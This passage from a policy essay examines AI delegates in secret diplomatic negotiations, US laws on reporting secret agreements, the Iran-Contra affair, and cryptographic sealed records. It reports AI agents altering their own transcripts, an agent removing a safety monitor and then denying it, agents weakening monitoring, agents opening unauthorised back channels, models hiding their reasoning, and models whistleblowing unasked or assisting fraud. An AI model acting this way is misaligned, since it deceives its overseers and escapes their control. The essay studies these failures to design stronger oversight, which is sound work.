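Records can also be wrong or incomplete. The agents in the OpenAI case had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. The datasets also missed a small part of what the agents had done and said to one another. Because there was so much to read, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A committee with 15 members and a few staff would also have too much to read if a delegate had exchanged thousands of messages with B.

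A delegate also may not write down its reasons. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. So a president might tell the delegate to keep the radar station out of its notes, and the delegate might be able to comply while still bargaining over it. The delegate would have to mention the station to B at some point, but the president could make the promise about the station by telephone instead, leaving no record of it in the log.

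Even an accurate transcript of the talks may not be enough. The judge in the grocery experiment could identify a "fair price" as misleading because it had access to the seller's true limit. After training, the sellers' prices rose but their messages stayed bland, so the messages alone revealed little. The committee would therefore need to see the president's instructions and the delegate's limits as well as the transcript.

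Forethought recommends logging how officials use AI and reviewing the logs, but accepts that a determined leader could remove many such safeguards. It places more hope in arrangements that a leader cannot change alone, such as the terms on which an AI company supplies a government. A's contract for the delegate could require the supplier to stop the service if someone disables the log. Forethought also suggests that many leaders abuse power only when they have an easy chance. A president who would not break a law to hide the radar promise might still hide it if that took only one sentence in a prompt, and a log sent automatically to someone else would remove the temptation.

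### Whether the delegate should tell someone unasked

If AI delegates replace people who might have exposed a secret, one remedy is to let the delegates expose it themselves. A delegate could send the private letter to the security committee or a newspaper if it judged that the president was doing wrong.

In tests, AI models have sometimes reported their users' misconduct. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong and the model had been given tools and told to act boldly. It sometimes locked the users out of systems or emailed the press and the police. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested several families of models on invented cases of misconduct and found that they differed widely in how often they reported it. Models reported much more often when told to act morally, and less often when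 the task was harder or they had more alternatives to reporting. A delegate busy with a complicated negotiation might therefore be less likely to report than a simple test would suggest, and a line in its instructions could make it more or less likely to do so.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent tests in which leading models assisted fraud in some cases and coached whistleblowers in others. It lists both among failures of alignment, meaning that the models did not behave as their developers should want. Someone who worries about missing helpers will find the fraud cases more alarming, but a president would have good reason to object to a delegate that encouraged the foreign ministry's staff to leak.

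One argument for letting the delegate report is that it may be the only witness. An aide who stays silent can assume that somebody else might speak, but an AI delegate can't if only the president and B's leader also know about the promise. The delegate also has nothing to lose by reporting, whereas human whistleblowers often give up their careers, and many people who see wrongdoing keep quiet for that reason.

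An AI system can't be fired or jailed for exposing a secret, which is also a reason for caution. Those risks make people check their facts and report only serious cases. A mistaken tendency to report would also appear in every office that used the same model. Most of the secrets it exposed would probably be legitimate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 orders, and disclosing them to a newspaper could not be undone.

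The delegate may also lack relevant information. It has access to the negotiation but perhaps not to the briefing that the president gave the committee's chair over dinner. If the delegate were willing to report the president, B could feed it false evidence that the president was betraying the country. And a legislator who received an unexpected message that appeared to come from the delegate would have to work out whether the delegate or B's hackers had written it.

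Developers have mostly opposed unasked reporting. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that it might be right in principle for an AI to report severe misconduct after exhausting other options. For now, though, it tells Claude to more or less rule this out, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec leads to a similar result.

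This seems right for the radar promise. The delegate can still refuse an unlawful order and answer the committee's questions, but it should not contact legislators or reporters on its own initiative. Under this rule, some illegal secrets that a human aide would have exposed will stay hidden, and more will if the committee never learns that there is something to ask about. A better remedy is a law requiring certain terms to go to the committee automatically, so that the delegate does not have to decide whether the president deserves exposure.

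### Ordered secrets as cover for an agent's own

Overseers also need to know whether a delegate has begun keeping a secret on its own initiative, as when it promised B, without telling the president, that the naval exercise would be cancelled. Such secrets are harder to detect once delegates are allowed to keep others under orders.

In a hypothetical set of 100 settlements, one AI delegate has hidden a promise on its own initiative. Software compares the public version of each settlement with the delegates' logs and flags every deal with a missing term. If governments never allow secret terms, the software flags only that deal, and investigators find the culprit at once. If leaders have also ordered secrecy in ten other deals, the software flags 11, and only one of those warnings points to a disobedient delegate. Investigators who keep finding that a leader ordered the secrecy may stop checking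 the warnings.

A delegate might also sincerely mistake an ordinary instruction for permission to hide something. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. One was the agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. An instruction to "keep this confidential" is at least as easy to read too broadly. A delegate could take it to cover the naval exercise, the committee's questions, or its own mistakes.

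Agents can also open their own back channels. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. A and B might each send an AI delegate and agree to record everything that passes between them. If the two delegates found another way to exchange messages, they could settle terms that neither leader knew about. Officials who noticed the gap in the record might assume that their leader had ordered it and decide not to question it.

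Training may add to the problem, though there is little direct evidence. A delegate that keeps the radar promise from reporters but reveals it to the committee has to answer the same question differently depending on who asks. Developers can try to teach this distinction, but the model may get it wrong. The agents that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues tested changed their answers to suit their listeners without being told to. A blanket rule of openness would be easier to learn and to check, but it would rule out the temporary secrecy that a legislature might reasonably want to allow.

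A government that allows secret terms can make it easier to tell who hid one by requiring the president to put each order for secrecy in writing, naming the term and the people who may not know it. Anything else missing from the public version would count as the delegate's own concealment until someone showed otherwise. A general instruction such as "be discreet" would not authorize the delegate to hide a term, and an investigator who found the naval exercise in the log but not in any order would know to question the delegate. Since the delegate might alter its records, the investigator should get the order from the president, not from the delegate's copy.

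## How an overseer can be told what the public is not

A written order for secrecy helps A's legislature only if somebody outside the president's office reads it while the term is still secret. The United States has two laws meant to ensure this, one for agreements with other countries and one for covert operations. The radar promise could escape both laws, but they contain rules worth copying. Cryptography can make such rules harder to break.

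### What the State Department must report

A congressional subcommittee set up in 1969 discovered that the executive branch had made military aid and base agreements without telling Congress. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Act required the State Department to send Congress every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. If the president thought publicity would harm national security, the text went only to the two foreign affairs committees, which had to keep it secret until the president lifted the secrecy requirement.

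Congress rewrote the Act in 2022. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, sets these deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The agency that made the agreement sends the text to the State Department | 15 days after concluding it |
| The department sends it to both parties' leaders in Congress and the two foreign affairs committees | The end of the following month |
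| The department reports again when the agreement takes effect | The end of the following month |
| The department publishes the text, unless it is exempt | 120 days after it takes effect |

The text includes any side letter made in conjunction with the agreement, whatever its title and even if the governments signed it on a different day. Officials must put oral agreements into writing so that they can report them. Classified material goes to Congress in a classified annex, which the department does not publish. If A had this law and the radar letter were legally binding, the foreign affairs committees would read it. Voters might not learn that it existed, because the Act requires no public notice of a classified agreement.

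The committees may not see it until two months after signing, because an agreement concluded on 1 December is due by 31 January. GAO found that the department reported 90 of 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. One agreement took almost five months to arrive. In the radar case, a delay that long would leave the committees about a month before the station closed.

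GAO left classified agreements out of this count, so the count does not measure how promptly Congress receives the ones most like the radar promise. GAO also checked only what agencies had handed in. Each month the department asks more than 100 agencies for their nonbinding instruments, but tells them to reply only if they have one. GAO suggested periodically asking agencies to confirm that they had left nothing out, and the department called this unreasonable. A's law should require a signed confirmation, because a false one would be evidence against the official who signed it, whereas a missing reply can look like an oversight.

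### Promises that escape the Act

A president can avoid the Act's reporting requirement by making a promise nonbinding. A nonbinding promise must be reported only if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the Senate committee's senior Democrat asked for the arrangement under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The next month's report included the text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). But the secretary of state had already announced that arrangement, and senators can't ask for one they don't know exists.

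The Act exempts nonbinding promises that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. The Act also does not clearly require anyone to write down a nonbinding promise that a leader makes aloud. A truly one-sided commitment is not an international agreement under the State Department's regulations in the Federal Register (2023), though officials must check whether it is part of a larger exchange.

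Robert Kennedy's assurance to Dobrynin was spoken, concerned missiles and, according to Bundy, only described what the president already intended to do. A modern president could use all three points to argue that the Act did not apply. Under the regulations, breaking them does not affect an agreement's validity, so a foreign government has little reason to insist on a report to Congress.

Outsiders can now try to enforce part of the Act. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security site, sued the State Department over unpublished agreements, and on 31 August 2026 a federal court let most of the case proceed (Anderson, 2026, *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*). The court reasoned that Congress had given the public a right to these texts. That reasoning would not help outsiders obtain a classified radar letter, because the department does not have to publish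 it.

### Telling eight leaders

A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president must approve each one in a signed document called a finding, and normally reports it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may report it to only eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

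Congress created this option in 1980, after Jimmy Carter told the committees about a failed hostage rescue in Iran only once it was over. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, wanted future presidents to tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

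The rule excludes traditional diplomacy, so it would not normally cover the radar promise, but A could adopt a similar rule for settlements. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a president who tells only the eight must give them written reasons. Within 180 days, the president must either let the full committees see the finding or give the eight new reasons for waiting. Meanwhile, the other committee members must be told that a restricted finding exists and be given a general description of it. This makes the secret shallow for them, and they can press their leaders about it. But the president can renew the restriction indefinitely, and the eight cannot veto the action.

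### What happened in Iran-Contra

In 1985 and 1986 Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, despite an American embargo, hoping to free hostages in the Middle East. White House staff used some of the proceeds to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had banned military aid to them.

Reagan could have told only the eight leaders about the arms sales, but he told none of them. He approved the first sales orally, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair*. The CIA then justified another shipment with a retroactive finding, which John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later admitted destroying. A draft of the next finding contained the usual instruction to inform the intelligence committees. The CIA's general counsel bracketed that sentence and wrote in the opposite instruction. In the version he signed on 17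 January 1986, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), Reagan instructed the CIA's director "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress".

The secret came out by accident and from abroad. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying supplies to the contras, and the surviving crew member said he worked for the CIA. On 3 November a Lebanese publication revealed the arms sales. Later that month the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the contras.

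Reagan said he had broken no law. He told reporters he could put off telling Congress "until such time as I believe it can safely be done" (transcript in the Los Angeles Times, 1986). By then he had waited ten months since signing the January finding, and under his reading of the law he could have waited longer.

Officials kept deceiving Congress after the affair was exposed. In 1987, the majority on the congressional investigating committees concluded that a small group had told "neither the secretary of state, the Congress nor the American people", according to excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). This was at least partly wrong, because Lawrence Walsh, the prosecutor who investigated the affair, later obtained an aide's notes showing that the secretary of state, George Shultz, had known about arms shipments in 1985. Investigators did not receive the most revealing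 notes until 1990 and 1991. Much of the best evidence of the cover-up surfaced too late for most prosecutions, according to the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* of Walsh's report.

Shultz and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had opposed the sales, but they could not veto them, and Reagan could fire them both. The eight leaders could not have vetoed the sales either, but they could have threatened the CIA's funding.

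In 1991 Congress required every finding to be in writing, allowing 48 hours to write one up in an emergency, and banned retroactive findings. A president who gives no advance notice must now inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. This gives a president who wants fewer people to know a reason to tell the eight beforehand. But the law does not define "timely", so a president could still try Reagan's argument. A's law should set a number of days.

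### Writing and fingerprinting the record

Reporting laws rely on officials to hand over the true text, and a sealed record makes that text much harder to change afterwards. Suppose A requires a sealed record of every settlement, and the delegate has just agreed with B on the radar promise.

The delegate writes down every term, who must carry it out and by when, and attaches its instructions and the messages it exchanged with B. Software that the delegate cannot edit should store this record, because some agents have tried to alter their own transcripts. Both governments sign the finished text, and A's security committee reads it before the deal takes effect.

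A then publishes the record's hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing "six months" to "sixteen months" produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. When the record opens, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one, so the president cannot quietly substitute a milder version.

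A reporter might try to guess the term by typing "A will close the radar station within six months", computing the fingerprint and looking for a match. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint and keeps that number in the sealed record.

Publishing a fingerprint can turn a deep secret into a shallow one. Suppose A publishes fingerprints only for settlements with secret terms. The fingerprint reveals nothing about radar, but legislators now know that they have not seen the whole deal. If A instead publishes a fingerprint for every settlement, legislators learn only that this settlement might contain a secret term. That gives them much weaker notice but is less likely to give the term away.

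### Splitting the key

The software also encrypts the record so that only someone with the key can read it. It then divides the key among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it. The five might be the security committee's chair, the leader of the opposition, a senior judge, the national archivist and an official from the president's office.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software hides it in a curve, such as

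*y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*²

and gives each holder one point on the curve: (1, 12), (2, 23), (3, 40), (4, 63) or (5, 92). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three holders can work out where it crosses the vertical axis, at 7. Two holders cannot, because many such curves pass through two points. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key, however powerful the holders' computers are.

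If more holders are needed to open the record, it is less likely to leak early but easier to obstruct. The table uses invented figures, in which each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of giving up their part early and a 20 percent chance of failing to produce it when the record is due to open.

| Parts needed | Chance the record can open early | Chance it cannot open on time |
|---|---|---|
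| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 8 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 6 percent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 67 percent |

Requiring three parts keeps both risks fairly low, but only if the holders are independent. If the president chooses three loyal friends, they can keep the record closed forever by discarding their parts. The president should therefore choose no more than two holders. Several institutions should also keep copies of the encrypted file, because the key is useless if someone deletes the only copy.

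Finally, the law fixes an opening date and requires the holders to publish their parts that day. Cryptographers have looked for ways to enforce a date without relying on people. In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years of continuous computing. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. For a record due to open in a year, the holders are probably more dependable than a puzzle.

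### Revealing one fact without the rest

Legislators may need to know something about the record before it opens. For example, before voting to spend money on new aircraft, they might ask whether A has secretly promised B any payments. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues discuss how people can use sensitive information for an agreed purpose without exposing it for others. A sniffer dog at an airport does something similar, since it can find explosives without anyone opening every suitcase. They identify five requirements:

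| Requirement | In the radar case |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Legislators get an answer without reading the record |
| Output privacy | The answer does not let them work out the other terms |
| Input verification | The answer comes from the record that A fingerprinted |
| Output verification | Legislators can check that the answer is correct |
| Flow governance | The president cannot change alone who may ask what |

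One method is to fingerprint each term separately and publish a single fingerprint that combines the results. If the station's closure becomes public early, A can release that term and prove it was in the original record, while the others stay sealed.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the record has a field for money, the president could prove that A promised B less than $10 million without disclosing the amount. In 2014 physicists proposed a similar method for arms control, which would let inspectors confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning its design. These proofs need a statement precise enough to check by calculation or measurement, and "no term weakens our defences" is too vague. A long series of precise questions could reveal the term, just as a reporter could identify a base by halving the list of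 possibilities with each question, so the committee should limit the number of questions.

Secure hardware could protect the negotiation itself. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, where the computer's owner cannot read or change it, and certify which program ran. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Matthew Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues model an inventor who wants to sell an idea but fears that the buyer will hear it and refuse to pay. Each sends an AI agent into the sealed area. The inventor's agent can reveal everything there, because the idea does not leave unless the buyer's agent pays. In the model, this can remove the inventor's reason to withhold information, and spending caps and minimum prices preserve most of the benefit when the agents make mistakes.

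A and B could use the same arrangement to compare concessions without risking a leak if the talks fail. But an arrangement that erases the record of failed talks could also erase the record of successful ones, and a president could use it to hide evidence of a deal. A's committee should insist on a program that releases a deal only after it has written the record, encrypted it and published its fingerprint.

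The hardware also has limits. Stephenson and colleagues find that when an idea is worth more than the hardware can safely protect, the inventor should disclose only part of it. Military secrets may well be worth that much to a rival government. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from leading secure chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machines.

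### What a sealed record cannot do

A fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record, but not that the record was complete. If the president promises the radar closure by telephone, the delegate may never hear of it, and every check on the record will still pass. A clause saying that promises outside the record are not binding would help, unless B trusted the president's word anyway.

B might also refuse to allow any record, perhaps to hide the deal from its own allies. A can still write one without B's signature, but the delegate should tell B that A will do so. If B then leaves the talks, A may lose a settlement that would have prevented a war. If the president drops the record to save the talks, the committee should at least hear why before the deal takes effect.

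Splitting the key does not prevent leaks by people who have already read the text. A committee member can still tell a reporter about the radar station from memory. A can reduce this risk by telling fewer people, as under the eight-leader rule, but a president can more easily win over or intimidate a smaller group.

An overseer who reads the record but may not discuss it can also be nearly powerless. Critics of the eight-leader rule complain that the leaders cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to committee colleagues. After a restricted briefing on secret surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that, without staff or legal advice, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms and released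 it in 2005, after the *New York Times* exposed the programme.

Rockefeller's envelope later proved that he had objected, but it did not stop the surveillance. A's overseers should therefore have a lawyer cleared to read the record, the right to add a written objection to it, and the power to delay the deal for a few days. Their objections and votes should become public when the terms do because, as Sagar warns, voters cannot otherwise tell whether overseers did their job.

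### Kennedy's promise under seal

In 1962, sealed envelopes in five safes could have done roughly what these tools do. Khrushchev had asked for the promise in writing, so he would probably have accepted them, but Kennedy refused to sign even a confidential letter.

Suppose the law had required Kennedy to record the promise and tell eight congressional leaders within two days. Khrushchev would already have announced the withdrawal by the time they heard. A leak the following week could still have done serious damage by stiffening Turkey's resistance and making Khrushchev doubt that the Jupiters would be removed. The settlement might have survived, because Khrushchev had publicly committed himself too, but Kennedy had good reason to worry. Any public notice would have had to be a routine one covering every American agreement, since a notice for this settlement alone would have pointed to the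 Jupiters.

If the envelopes had opened after a year, the public would have learned of the trade in October 1963, six months after the last Jupiter in Turkey came down. NATO allies would have been angry, but the exchange would already have been complete. Kennedy would have had to defend it a year before the next presidential election, and Robert Kennedy's remark about his own career suggests that neither brother would have welcomed that. But if Rusk's account of the U Thant plan is right, Kennedy was preparing for a trade that would have been public immediately, so he could presumably have accepted disclosure a year later.

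The record would also have changed Rusk's closed hearing in January 1963. If Kennedy had also told the committee's chairman, the chairman would have known that Rusk's answer to Hickenlooper was false. He would then have had to choose between correcting Rusk and keeping the secret, unless the rules had already required Rusk to decline the question.
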